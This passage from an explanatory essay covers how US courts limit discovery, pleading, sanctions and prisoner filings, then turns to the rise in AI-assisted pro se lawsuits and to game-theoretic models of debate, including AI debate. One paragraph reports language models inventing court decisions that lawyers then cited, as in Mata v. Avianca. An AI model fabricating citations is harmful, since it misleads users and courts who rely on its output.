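Rule 34 requires a party to produce documents as it ordinarily keeps them, or to organise and label them according to the categories in the request. If the mills label 5,000 documents as communications with competitors, the bakery can read that group, the most promising one, in 100 hours. The rule doesn't require the mills to point out the damaging email. A company with badly organised files may also comply by producing them as they are, although a judge can order it to do more. The company must normally produce electronic files in the form in which it keeps them or in another reasonably usable form, so the bakery can often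 search them by name and date.

This rule protects the opponent rather than the judge, who never reads most of the documents. It reduces the work of finding the email without requiring the mills to produce fewer documents.

### Written arguments, evidence and trial time

Federal trial courts set page or word limits for the parties' written arguments, called briefs, through local rules and individual judges' orders. The national rules for appeals normally allow 13,000 words for each side's main brief and 6,500 for a reply. These limits mostly protect judges, and courts can allow longer briefs on request. A party could still divide 13,000 words among thirty weak arguments, but it gains little by stating each in a sentence or two, because appeals courts commonly refuse to consider an argument that a party mentions without developing.

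At trial, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge exclude relevant evidence when disadvantages such as unfair prejudice, confusion, wasted time or needless repetition substantially outweigh its value. If twelve bakers are ready to testify that flour prices rose on the same Monday, the judge might hear two and exclude the rest. This spares the jury the repetition and saves the other side from having to question ten more witnesses. The rule works badly when the judge can't tell in advance whether a witness will repeat earlier testimony, so judges often ask lawyers to summarize what each witness will say.

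A judge can also limit the total time for evidence. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the federal appeals court in Chicago approved a limit of 26 days for each side's main case, which the trial judge had set after reviewing summaries of the testimony and exhibits. A year later, in *Flaminio v. Honda*, the same court criticised rigid limits in hours because they made lawyers preoccupied with the clock. The rules on case management now expressly allow reasonable time limits, and many judges count the hours each side spends questioning witnesses, including those called by the other side.

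Under this system, a party that calls many unnecessary witnesses uses up its own time. If the mills question twelve such witnesses for an hour each, and the bakery needs twenty minutes to challenge each one, the mills use twelve hours and the bakery uses four. Flooding a trial is therefore less attractive than a Gish gallop. Flooding could still work if the mills' witnesses present technical claims that the bakery needs its own experts to refute.

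| Limit | Usual amount | Whom it mainly protects | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogatories | 25 from each party to each other party | Opponent | Judge, or the parties by agreement |
| Depositions | 10 for each side, 7 hours each | Opponent and witnesses | Judge, or the parties by agreement |
| Appeal briefs | 13,000 words, and 6,500 for a reply | Judges | Appeals court |
| Repetitive evidence | No fixed number | Judge, jury and opponent | Trial judge |
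| Trial time | Set for each case | Judge, jury and opponent | Trial judge |

### Whether discovery limits save work

Most cases involve little discovery. *Discovery Management* (Kakalik, Hensler and colleagues, 1998) summarises an earlier study of 3,000 cases that ended in 1975. Half had no discovery, and fewer than 5 per cent had more than ten requests. In the 1998 study's own data from the 1990s, lawyers spent no time on discovery in 38 per cent of general civil cases, although the costs in a minority were very high.

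Later surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, also found modest costs in typical cases. *Discovery and Disclosure Practice, Problems, and Proposals for Change* (Willging, Shapard and colleagues, 1997) used responses from nearly 1,200 lawyers in recently closed cases and found that discovery typically accounted for about half of litigation expenses but only about 3 per cent of the amount at stake. *Federal Judicial Center National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) covered lawyers whose cases had closed in late 2008 and found a median total litigation cost of $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. These figures come from lawyers' own estimates, and medians show little about the rare enormous cases that worried the Supreme Court.

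RAND, a research institute, tested whether court management reduces these costs. In 1990 Congress ordered ten federal districts to adopt a set of case-management principles, and RAND compared them with ten other districts. In its 1996 evaluation, which used more than 10,000 cases, lawyer hours weren't significantly lower in districts that limited interrogatories. In 1998 Kakalik and colleagues analysed the project's data in more detail, concentrating on the cases filed in 1992 and 1993. They associated the limit with about sixteen fewer hours of lawyers' work, but found almost no evidence that it made cases shorter.

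A saving of sixteen hours would be useful, but the estimate is fragile. Only four of the twenty districts had no limit. Before statistical adjustment, the median lawyer worked 80 hours per client in districts with a limit and 66 in districts without one. The saving appears only after the researchers adjust for other differences between cases and districts, and because the limits were not assigned at random, the adjustments may have missed some of them.

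Rules requiring parties to disclose information early, without waiting for a request, made no significant difference to lawyers' hours or the length of cases. Lawyers reported that half of these disclosures were "pro forma". Requiring good-faith efforts to settle discovery disputes before involving the judge also had no significant effect. An earlier deadline for finishing discovery was more effective. Kakalik and colleagues estimated that reducing a district's typical discovery period from 180 to 120 days would save about fifteen hours of lawyers' work and end a case about 55 days sooner, though they regarded these estimates as upper bounds on what other districts could expect.

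None of the policies significantly changed lawyers' views on whether the procedure was fair. But we can't infer from hours of work or lawyers' opinions whether the right side won more or less often. The studies also predate the 2015 proportionality rule, so we can't use them to judge whether it reduced costs or prevented honest parties from finding evidence.

### What happened to dismissals after *Iqbal*

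The evidence on the plausibility test is better. *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011) compared cases from before *Twombly* and after *Iqbal* in 23 federal districts that handled about half of all federal civil cases. It used the courts' own records because earlier studies had relied on the legal database Westlaw, which probably over-represents successful motions to dismiss. It excluded prisoners and people without lawyers.

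Defendants moved to dismiss within 90 days in 6.2 per cent of cases filed in 2009–2010, up from 4.0 per cent of those filed in 2005–2006. The share of these motions that judges granted at least in part rose from 66 per cent in 2006 to 75 per cent in 2010. But the whole increase came from orders that let the plaintiff amend the complaint. The share granted without permission to amend fell from 45 to 40 per cent. After adjusting for the district, the type of case and earlier amendments, the increase in successful motions was significant only in disputes over mortgages and similar debts. These disputes had multiplied after the housing crisis, and judges often dismissed them for reasons unrelated to *Twombly*.

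In *Update on Resolution of Rule 12(b)(6) Motions Granted with Leave to Amend*, Cecil, Cort and colleagues (2011) then followed 543 cases in which judges had allowed a new complaint, and found that plaintiffs filed one in 64 per cent of these cases. After counting the results of these second attempts and excluding mortgage and debt cases, they found that defendants' success rate was only 2.5 percentage points higher in 2010 than in 2006, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

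This is a null result for most types of case, but it doesn't prove that the new test had no effect. In civil rights cases, defendants' success rate rose from 58.6 to 67.0 per cent. The increase wasn't statistically significant, but it was large enough to matter if real. *Twombly* was an antitrust case, but the March study included only 21 orders in antitrust cases, too few to analyse separately.

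A stable success rate can also hide a rise in dismissals. If defendants had won 60 per cent of their motions in both periods, the increase in motions alone would have raised successful motions from 24 to 37 in every thousand cases. Hoffman makes a related criticism in *Twombly and Iqbal's Measure*, pointing out that the Center had found plaintiffs twice as likely to face a motion to dismiss. That finding is an adjusted estimate for injury and similar cases in three districts, where the rate rose from 2.9 to 5.8 per cent. Across all cases, the unadjusted rate rose by about half.

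The success rate also doesn't capture what happened before anyone filed a motion. Some plaintiffs may have added facts to their complaints, and others may have decided not to sue. *The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal* reports a fairly precise estimate of zero for the effect of *Twombly* on dismissals. It also discusses work by the legal scholar Jonah Gelbach, whose method could give only a minimum estimate of the two decisions' combined effect. Even for employment discrimination, that minimum was only about 1 per cent of all cases, partly because most defendants never ask for dismissal.

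### When the other side has the proof

The main objection to early dismissal is that it can defeat an honest plaintiff who hasn't yet been able to find the evidence. The bakery can't quote the mills' private emails in its complaint, and without discovery it may never see them. The same problem affects an employee who suspects discrimination but hasn't seen how the employer treated other workers. A limit on discovery can cause a milder version, because the eleventh witness may be the one who knows about the agreement.

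Alexander Reinert tested whether complaints that look weak at the start are in fact weak. According to Cecil and colleagues, he examined cases from the 1990s in which an appeals court had reversed a dismissal. Back in the trial court, these cases succeeded about as often as civil cases in general, which suggests that a judge who rejects thin complaints may reject many good claims. However, plaintiffs choose which dismissals to appeal, and appeals courts reverse only some of those, so these cases were probably stronger than the average dismissed case. The Center's researchers also acknowledged that their overall null result doesn't rule out harm to plaintiffs who need facts from the defendant.

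Defenders of the test can reply that a plaintiff needs only enough facts to suggest wrongdoing, and may rely on circumstantial evidence. Courts often let the plaintiff try again, and judges have some freedom to permit discovery before they rule on a motion to dismiss. *Taming Twombly, Even After Iqbal* (Hartnett, 2010) considers this possibility at length. A judge could let the bakery see the messages the mills' sales managers exchanged in one week before deciding whether the case should continue. This would cost little and could reveal an agreement that the bakery had no other way to prove.

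The Supreme Court rejected a similar suggestion in *Twombly*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had offered to start with discovery about the alleged conspiracy, but their complaint didn't say who had agreed to it or when, so even this first stage would have meant searching seven years of records at four huge companies. Early discovery is therefore most practical when the plaintiff already knows roughly where to look. The bakery can name a week and a few managers, but a plaintiff who knows only that something went wrong can't propose such a narrow search, even if the claim is true.

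## Penalties and filing barriers for baseless claims in court

Limits on quantity apply to honest and dishonest parties alike. A court can instead penalise a party whose claim turns out to be baseless, or charge a fee to everyone who files. United States courts have tried both, and both hindered stronger claims as well as weak ones.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a baseless claim if the chance *p* that the court detects and punishes it, multiplied by the size of the penalty *F*, is greater than the expected gain *G*:

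p × F > G

Suppose a plaintiff expects a baseless lawsuit to bring in $20,000 because the defendant will pay to avoid a trial. To deter the lawsuit, the penalty must be more than $80,000 if the court punishes one such lawsuit in four, or more than $400,000 if it punishes one in twenty.

The chance of detection, *p*, also depends on what detection costs, because the defendant usually has to show that the claim was baseless. Suppose this takes $15,000 of extra legal work and the judge agrees half the time. The defendant will ask for a penalty only if the award would be more than $30,000. If the usual award is $10,000, the defendant won't ask, and *p* falls to zero. A larger fine doesn't help if the court keeps the money, because the defendant still pays for the proof and gets nothing back. Claims that are too expensive to check are therefore also hard to deter.

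Letting defendants keep large awards gives them a reason to look for baseless claims, but also a reason to accuse honest plaintiffs. Judges also make mistakes, and if they wrongly punish one honest claim in fifty, an $80,000 penalty costs honest plaintiffs an average of $1,600 per claim. That would discourage anyone whose claim is worth $1,000.

### Mandatory sanctions

The main federal penalty for baseless claims comes from *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer or self-represented party who signs a court paper certifies that it has a proper purpose and that its legal and factual claims have some basis. The original version required little more than good faith and, according to the official notes, "has not been effective in deterring abuses". In 1983 the rule's drafters added a requirement for a reasonable inquiry before signing. They also wrote that judges "shall impose"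 a sanction for a violation, which could include paying the other side's legal fees.

The drafters of the 1983 version foresaw that parties might start arguing about sanctions instead of the original dispute ("satellite litigation"), and told judges to keep such arguments short. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* (2023) says this version still "proved so unworkable" that by 1989 the committee responsible for it had decided to consider changing it again.

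The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) has the best measurements of the problem. The Center searched the records of 55,328 cases in five federal districts and found 980 in which someone had sought sanctions or a judge had raised them. After allowing for unfinished cases, it estimated that this would happen in 2 to 3 per cent of cases. These disputes were less common than complaints about satellite litigation might suggest, but they took effort and usually produced no sanction. The targets filed written opposition to about two-thirds or more of the requests, and judges imposed a sanction in only 20 to 31 per cent of their rulings, depending on the district.

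The rule was meant to discourage baseless claims, but many of the requests for sanctions under it were themselves weak. In the Center's survey of federal trial judges, 95 per cent of those who answered the question said that at least some requests were groundless, and 31 per cent said that many or most were.

The penalties were also small. The median award to an opponent ranged from $1,000 in one district to $3,776 in another, and the largest single award was $50,000. Even a guaranteed penalty of $3,776 would not deter a plaintiff who expects to gain $20,000. Lawyers may have worried more about their reputations than about the money, though. Two-thirds of judges had warned a lawyer that a filing might lead to sanctions.

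Sanctions were hard to predict. One Arizona judge imposed them in none of the rulings the researchers studied, and another did so in 57 per cent. The researchers didn't establish why, and the two judges may have heard different kinds of cases. A lawyer who can't tell which arguments will be penalised may avoid reasonable ones as well as baseless ones.

### Whether the sanctions worked

About 41 per cent of judges thought the problem of groundless lawsuits had eased since 1983, and 43 per cent thought it hadn't changed. These are impressions, since nobody had counted groundless lawsuits before and after 1983. Judges also thought the rule deterred groundless complaints better than groundless denials by defendants. One reason may be that defendants can often truthfully say they don't yet know whether an allegation is correct.

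When the Federal Judicial Center asked judges to rate eight methods of dealing with weak claims, 51 per cent called prompt rulings on motions to dismiss "very effective", compared with 23 per cent for Rule 11. A prompt ruling removes a weak claim without a second argument about whether its author should have known it was weak.

The evidence on whether sanctions harmed honest parties is mixed. Judges sanctioned plaintiffs more often than defendants, and critics feared that this would discourage civil rights lawyers from making new legal arguments. One of the Center's researchers read every civil rights case that had led to sanctions in the five districts, and found none in which a judge had punished a good-faith argument for changing the law. But this was one person's assessment, and it couldn't include arguments that lawyers had decided not to make. In published decisions from 1984 to 1989,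 appeals courts reversed 69 sanctions, and in about 13 of those cases they decided that the punished party's underlying claim or defence had been right.

### The 21-day withdrawal period

In 1993 the drafters changed "shall" to "may" in Rule 11, so judges no longer had to punish every violation, although 80 per cent of the judges surveyed had wanted to keep the 1983 version. The drafters also limited sanctions to what is enough to deter violations, and said that any money should ordinarily go to the court instead of the opponent. This gives litigants less reason to make accusations, but also less reason to look for real violations.

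The other main change was a 21-day grace period. A party that wants sanctions must first send its request to the opponent, and may file it with the court only if the opponent hasn't withdrawn or corrected the claim by the end of that period. According to the notes in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, some parties had clung to doubtful claims under the old version because abandoning them might look like an admission. The new version gives an honest party that discovers a mistake a reason to correct it.

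A dishonest party can use the same period to avoid a penalty. If a plaintiff makes 24 baseless claims and the defendant spends $2,000 preparing a request for sanctions on each, the plaintiff can withdraw all 24 without penalty after the defendant has spent $48,000. If the defendant can afford to challenge only eight, the plaintiff can withdraw those and keep the other sixteen, much like a policy debater who drops whichever arguments the other team answers well. A judge can also act without a request from the opponent, in which case withdrawing the claims no longer guarantees avoiding a penalty, but the judge has to notice the problem first.

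The 1993 version also helps honest plaintiffs when the other side holds the evidence. They may make a factual claim without proof if they say specifically that evidence is likely to emerge after investigation. The bakery that suspected a conspiracy between flour mills could make its claim this way, but it would have to stop pressing the claim if discovery turned up nothing.

### Filing fees for prisoners

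Charging a fee for every lawsuit avoids disputes over who deserves a penalty. Congress used this approach in the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. *Inmate Litigation* (Schlanger, 2003) reports that in 1995 inmates of prisons and jails filed nearly 40,000 federal civil lawsuits, 19 per cent of the total, and that fewer than 15 per cent of inmate plaintiffs succeeded.

Courts had previously waived the filing fee for prisoners who couldn't afford it. The Act made these prisoners pay it in instalments of 20 per cent of their monthly income. The fee was then $150, and prison jobs paid from under a dollar to a few dollars a day, so the fee could amount to months of wages.

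The Act also has a three-strikes rule. A prisoner who has had three cases dismissed as frivolous, malicious or legally insufficient must pay the whole fee in advance, unless the prisoner is in imminent danger of serious physical injury. The rule relies on earlier rulings, so courts don't need a separate hearing about blame. But a prisoner with three strikes and no savings may be unable to bring a good fourth claim.

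Some Supreme Court justices worried that if a third strike didn't count until the appeal was over, prisoners would use the delay to file many more lawsuits. Alliance for Justice's *The Declining Prison Litigation Docket* reports no sign of this in the regions where courts had already adopted that rule. Prisoners would still have owed the full fee for each extra lawsuit.

Schlanger found that federal filings fell by 33 per cent between 1995 and 1997, and were 43 per cent below their 1995 level by 2001. The prison and jail population had grown by 23 per cent by then, so filings per inmate had fallen by more than half. Some cases probably moved elsewhere. Prisoners' lawsuits in New York's state courts roughly doubled, and state prisoners filed about 6,300 more federal habeas petitions, which challenge a person's imprisonment and cost only $5 to file. Other laws passed in 1996 had also encouraged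 habeas petitions, but even if all the additional petitions were relabelled civil rights lawsuits, they would explain little more than a third of the fall.

The courts saved money, but less than they might have. Schlanger estimated, using the courts' own formula, that the cost of handling a year's new cases fell from about $51 million in 1995 to $31 million in 2000. But court staff now had to collect instalments of a few dollars a month, sometimes for years, and the quickest tenth of cases took about ten days to close instead of five.

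### Whether the fee removed weak claims

A flat fee discourages low-value claims, which are not necessarily false. Suppose a guard deliberately breaks a prisoner's $50 radio, and the prisoner has a 90 per cent chance of winning. The claim is worth $45 on average, so it isn't worth paying $150 to file. Another prisoner has a 2 per cent chance of winning $20,000. That claim is worth $400 on average, so it is still worth filing. Schlanger accepts that federal courts may not be the right place for disputes over $50, but excluding them is a different aim from excluding baseless claims.

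The fee also works only if prisoners can estimate their chances. Most have no lawyer and may not know which facts matter legally. The fee won't stop a prisoner who is wrongly confident, and it may deter one who wrongly doubts a good claim.

Comparing the success rate of lawsuits before and after a barrier is introduced can test whether it removes mainly losing cases. Suppose 150 of 1,000 lawsuits would succeed, and a barrier removes 430 of them. If it removes only losing cases, 150 of the remaining 570 will succeed, or 26 per cent. If it removes winning and losing cases in equal proportion, the rate will stay at 15 per cent.

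Schlanger concluded that plaintiffs' success had instead declined. Asked whether the Act reduced bad cases while preserving good ones, she answered, "Yes to the first; probably no to the second." Schlanger's (2015) update, *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood*, also attributes a decline in plaintiffs' victories to the Act. Fewer lawsuits would normally produce fewer victories, so that decline alone doesn't show that the barrier removed good claims.

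The test also can't isolate the effect of the fee, because the same Act required prisoners to complete the prison's own complaints procedure before suing and limited what their lawyers could earn. Both changes could make a good case harder to win. The result is therefore evidence that the Act as a whole did not leave a stronger set of cases.

### Permission to file and loser-pays costs

Courts can also issue a vexatious-litigant order, which requires someone with a record of abusive lawsuits to get a judge's permission before starting another. Under California's statute, a person can qualify by losing at least five lawsuits in seven years while representing themselves. A judge then allows a new lawsuit only if it appears to have merit and the person isn't filing it to harass or delay. Schlanger's survey of state laws also lists vexatious-litigant statutes in Florida, Hawaii, Ohio and Texas.

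These orders protect opponents, who don't have to answer a lawsuit until a judge has approved it, but the judge still has to read each request. They don't stop a person's first flood of claims. They can also be unfair if courts impose them too casually. The Federal Judicial Center found ten orders in Arizona that made prisoners certify future filings in more detail, and no judge had asked the prisoner to explain before issuing the order.

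In most American cases each side pays its own lawyers. A loser-pays rule makes the loser pay both sides' costs, without anyone having to prove that the claim was baseless. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40 per cent chance of winning $50,000, and would spend $10,000 against the defendant's $30,000. The plaintiff gains $10,000 on average by suing if each side pays its own costs, but loses $4,000 on average under a loser-pays rule. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the plaintiff would do slightly better under the loser-pays rule.

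The rule therefore discourages uncertain claims, including honest ones, and deters people with little money more than large companies. AI debate similarly penalises the losing side whether it was dishonest or merely mistaken. There is little evidence on how well such rules work in American courts. Of the eight methods in the 1991 survey, judges gave the lowest rating to making unsuccessful plaintiffs pay the defendant's legal fees, but the Center thought many of the judges had little experience of it.

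### Lawsuits in the age of AI

Before language models, the work of writing a complaint was a barrier to filing. Suppose a claim is worth $1,000 on average, the filing fee is $405, and writing the complaint takes 40 hours that the plaintiff values at $20 each. Filing costs $1,205, so the plaintiff doesn't sue. If AI reduces the work to five hours, the cost falls to $505 and suing becomes worthwhile, even though the claim is no stronger.

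*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The number of cases involving people without lawyers was stable for almost two decades, then began to rise in 2023.

| Measure | Before widespread AI | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year involving people without lawyers | 23,210 on average, 2005–2022 | 41,490 in 2025 |
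| Their share of civil cases | About 11% | 16.8% in 2025 |
| Entries in the court record in such a case's first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 in mid-2025 |
| Sampled complaints with detected AI text, with or without a lawyer | 0.1%, 2019–2022 | 18% in early 2026 |

The increase has continued. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports a further 29,323 cases in 2026 by May, already more than in all of 2023. Using about 2.8 million filings, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) similarly found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent.

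These counts show that filings rose, but not that AI caused the rise. The timing and the pattern across types of case are consistent with AI being the cause. Shah and Levy found the growth mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and hardly any in areas such as patents. However, in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, an official at the National Center for State Courts said that rising consumer debt could also have brought more people to court. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the AI-text detection as a limited signal. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms probably don't explain the increase, but the sample mixes lawyers' complaints with complaints from people without lawyers.

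Courts have more to read as a result. By mid-2025, the number of entries per court in the first 180 days of cases involving people without lawyers had risen by 158 per cent, because there were more of these cases and more activity in each. Cases in which people had lawyers also had 23 per cent more entries each. Yet cases didn't take noticeably longer.

The new lawsuits also didn't look obviously weaker. Among cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 per cent before the change and 63 per cent afterwards, while settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent. Clear victories stayed below 1 per cent, so few that a moderate fall in quality might not show up, and cases that last longer than six months may turn out differently. Still, these figures don't support the idea that the additional lawsuits are mainly spam. Some may come from people with reasonable claims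 who previously couldn't afford to make them.

Evidence from law firms is less neutral. Fisher Phillips, a firm that represents the employers being sued, counted a 49 per cent rise in one year in employment lawsuits by people without lawyers (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). That is consistent with the national figures.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and people have cited them in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York used Rule 11 to fine two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up and then stood by them. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case because she thought fines and embarrassment weren't deterring the practice. These cases don't show how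 common invented citations are, which Shah and Levy plan to measure in later work.

Penalties suit fake citations better than most offences because they are quick to detect. Checking whether twenty cited decisions exist, at five minutes each, takes less than two hours. Lawyers who use them also risk their careers. The threat is weaker against a person who has no lawyer and no money, and under Rule 11's official notes, judges should take the lack of legal advice into account.

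According to Shah and Levy, most federal trial courts now also require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing. This may prompt lawyers to check their citations, but a judge can't tell from the certification whether the argument is any good. If an AI-written brief cites twenty real decisions and misdescribes one, finding the error takes much longer than confirming that the decisions exist, because someone has to read them.

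## An economic model of debate rules when few arguments can be heard

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a dispute in which the listener has time for only a few arguments. The dispute is small enough to list every possible case, so economists can count exactly how many mistakes a debate rule produces, which nobody can do for the rules of real tournaments or courts.

### Five facts and 32 states

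One of the paper's examples is a dispute over two television channels. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays on which channel is better that day. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B, whatever the reports contain. Both have read all five. The listener has read none and wants to choose the channel that won on at least three days, but has time for only two reports.

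The debaters can't lie, because citing a report means showing it. They also can't cite a report that favours the other channel. The side with the weaker case can therefore mislead the listener only by choosing which facts to mention.

Each of the five reports favours A or B, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or states. To score a rule, Glazer and Rubinstein work out what happens in every state if both debaters play as well as possible, then count the states in which the listener picks the wrong channel. A state in which the listener would be wrong half the time counts as half a mistake.

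A listener with time for three reports could avoid all mistakes by asking Alice for three that favour A. With time for only two, simple counting is almost useless, because if each debater shows one report, the count is tied in 30 of the 32 states. A listener who guesses in those states will be wrong in 15 of them on average.

### The best rule for each format

Suppose only Alice speaks, and she wins if she shows any two reports in her favour. She wins wrongly in all ten states where exactly two reports favour A. The listener can do better by requiring both reports to come from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday. If three days favour A, at least two of them must fall in the same group, so Alice never loses a debate she should win. She now wins wrongly in only four states. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for a single speaker leads to fewer mistakes.

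If Alice and Bob choose their reports simultaneously, the minimum is five. In many states, each has to guess what the other will cite.

The best format lets Alice cite one report and Bob answer with another. The minimum is then three mistakes, and this rule achieves it:

| Alice cites | Bob wins only if he answers with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
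| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday favour A, so Alice should win. If she cites Wednesday, Bob answers with Thursday and wins. If she cites Friday, he can win with Monday or Thursday. But if she cites Tuesday, he needs Wednesday or Friday to win, and both favour A, so Alice cites Tuesday and wins.

If Friday favours B instead, Alice has only Tuesday and Wednesday. Bob can then answer Tuesday with Friday and Wednesday with Thursday, so Alice loses, as she should.

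Under this rule, the listener wrongly chooses Alice when her only good days are Monday and Tuesday, or Wednesday and Thursday. The listener wrongly chooses Bob when Alice's good days are Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because Bob has a winning answer to each of them. The listener chooses correctly in the other 29 states.

### Why the reply has to fit the argument

Under this rule Bob can't answer Monday with Wednesday, even though Wednesday's report is worth exactly as much as Tuesday's. This is because he would have cited Tuesday if it had favoured B, so citing Wednesday reveals that Tuesday favours A. The listener then knows that two days favour A and one favours B, and A has the majority in three of the four possible combinations for Thursday and Friday.

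If Bob answers with Tuesday, the listener can infer that Alice had no argument he couldn't answer, since she would have opened with it. Five states fit that inference, and Alice deserves to win in only one of them, so the listener has good reason to follow the rule even after hearing the debate. Announcing the rule beforehand may still help, because Glazer and Rubinstein describe another stable pattern of play, which produces seven mistakes.

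In this model, the order of two arguments can decide the debate. If Alice cites Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday, Alice wins. If she cites Wednesday and he answers with Monday, she also wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every rule with the minimum number of mistakes has at least one pair like this, so a listener who gives each argument a fixed strength is not using the best rule. A debater who gives the wrong answer concedes a fact that nobody mentioned, much as a team in policy debate concedes an argument it leaves unanswered.

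People seem to have some sense that a reply should be closely related to the argument it answers. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students at Tel Aviv University how to answer a report about Tuesday, 69 per cent preferred Wednesday's report to Thursday's. In another group of 38, half chose evidence about Manila over evidence about Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels as the best answer to evidence about Bangkok. These were small groups choosing replies to imaginary arguments, and their choices don't show that listeners who expect relevant replies make better decisions.

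The best rule is also hard to remember, and its list of permitted answers has no obvious logic. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later exposition by Glazer and Rubinstein, examines rules that people could state in ordinary language. If the reply must concern a neighbour of the fact it answers, so that only Tuesday or Thursday can answer Wednesday, the listener makes five mistakes. The 2001 paper considers a rule for the city example under which a reply to a Far Eastern city must name another Far Eastern city, and a reply to any other city must name one outside the Far East. The listener then makes seven mistakes, more than when hearing one speaker under a good rule. Requiring replies to be relevant can therefore do harm if the organiser defines relevance poorly.

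### Allowing claims without proof

All these rules make a debater prove each claim when making it. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the listener can avoid every mistake, and read at most one report, if this requirement is relaxed. Alice names three days that she says favour A, without showing any reports. Bob wins only if he can show that one of the three favours B. If three days do favour A, Alice can name them and Bob cannot rebut her. Otherwise at least one of the days she names favours B, and Bob shows the listener the report for that day.

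This rule, like the single-path rule in the 2018 AI debate protocol, copes well with a large number of arguments. In a dispute over 101 days, Alice would have to name 51, and the listener would still read only one report. But Bob has to know which of the 51 claims is false.

### Checking part of what a speaker says

Glazer and Rubinstein's second model, in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), has a single speaker with no opponent. The speaker can lie freely, and the listener can check only one fact. The listener can reject the speaker's request but cannot punish the speaker in any other way, whereas a court could impose a fine.

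Suppose a job applicant has had three previous jobs and deserves to be hired if at least two went well. The employer has time to phone only one former boss. The eight possible combinations of good and bad jobs are equally likely. If the applicant chooses whom the employer phones, anyone with at least one good job will be hired, which is a mistake in the three combinations with exactly one. The employer can reduce the mistakes to two by ignoring the third job and hiring anyone with a good reference from either of the others. No deterministic rule does better.

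But the employer can ask the applicant to name two jobs that went well, then toss a coin to decide which boss to phone. An applicant with two or three good jobs always passes. An applicant with only one has to add a false claim, which the employer catches half the time, and the applicant can't improve those odds. Three combinations have exactly one good job, so the average number of mistakes falls to 1.5.

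The odds are this good because the false claim is half of what the applicant says. They would be far worse for a single flaw in a long argument.

Some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose instead that there were only two jobs and both had to go well. An employer who phones only the first boss can't distinguish a deserving applicant from one whose second job went badly, and phoning only the second boss leaves the same problem with the first job. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under any rule, the chances of a mistake with these three applicants (the deserving one and the two with one bad job each) must add up to at least one, so the employer can only choose how to divide the mistakes among them.

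Random checks also work badly when most of the claims a speaker could make are false. In another of their examples, a defence lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Suppose each witness has named one of ten possible hours for a crime, so there are 100 combinations, and the witnesses agree in ten of them. The judge asks the lawyer to state both hours, then checks one at random. If the witnesses actually agree, the lawyer has to misstate one hour, and this goes undetected half the time. The judge therefore makes an average of five mistakes across the 100 combinations, compared with nine under the best rule that doesn't use chance.

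If the lawyer instead has to show that the witnesses agree, the claim is false in 90 combinations, and a random check would let through half of those. The judge would then make 45 mistakes, but would make only ten by rejecting the claim every time. For claims with two parts, one of these two methods always keeps the chance of a mistake to a third or less. Rejecting every claim is harsh, though, because every mistake is then made against an honest speaker.

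A rule can also favour one kind of honest speaker over another. Suppose an applicant has a score between 0 and 1 for each of two jobs, all combinations are equally likely, and the applicant deserves the post if the scores add up to at least 1. The best rule is to hire anyone who can prove a score of at least two-thirds in one job. It is wrong one time in six, compared with one in four if the employer checks a job without first hearing from the applicant. But it rejects a deserving applicant with two scores of 0.6 and hires an undeserving one with 0.7 and 0.1. An honest side whose case rests on several moderately good reasons would have the same difficulty.

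In a later paper, *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, the economists Carroll and Egorov (2019) found that a listener who randomly checks one part of a message can often learn everything the speaker knows. Whether the listener can do so depends on how the speaker's reward varies with what the listener believes, and they identify cases where it is impossible.

Who chooses the fact to check also matters. In a 2006 model where the speaker presents the evidence and the listener only accepts or rejects, Glazer and Rubinstein found that randomising gives the listener no advantage. Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, traced that result to a condition on the listener's preferences that need not hold when there are more than two possible decisions. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, found in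 a laboratory experiment that outcomes differed significantly depending on whether the speaker or the listener chose the fact to check.

### Debaters who know less and judges who infer less

The proofs in Glazer and Rubinstein's five-fact model are exact, but they assume that anyone can verify a fact once a debater raises it, that the debaters know everything, and that the listener draws sophisticated conclusions from what the debaters leave out. Glazer and Rubinstein did not intend the model as a general theory of debate.

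Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a judge who takes true evidence at face value and ignores why a debater selected it. If each side has as many turns as there are relevant facts, the judge reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal every fact. With one turn fewer, the judge can end up completely wrong.

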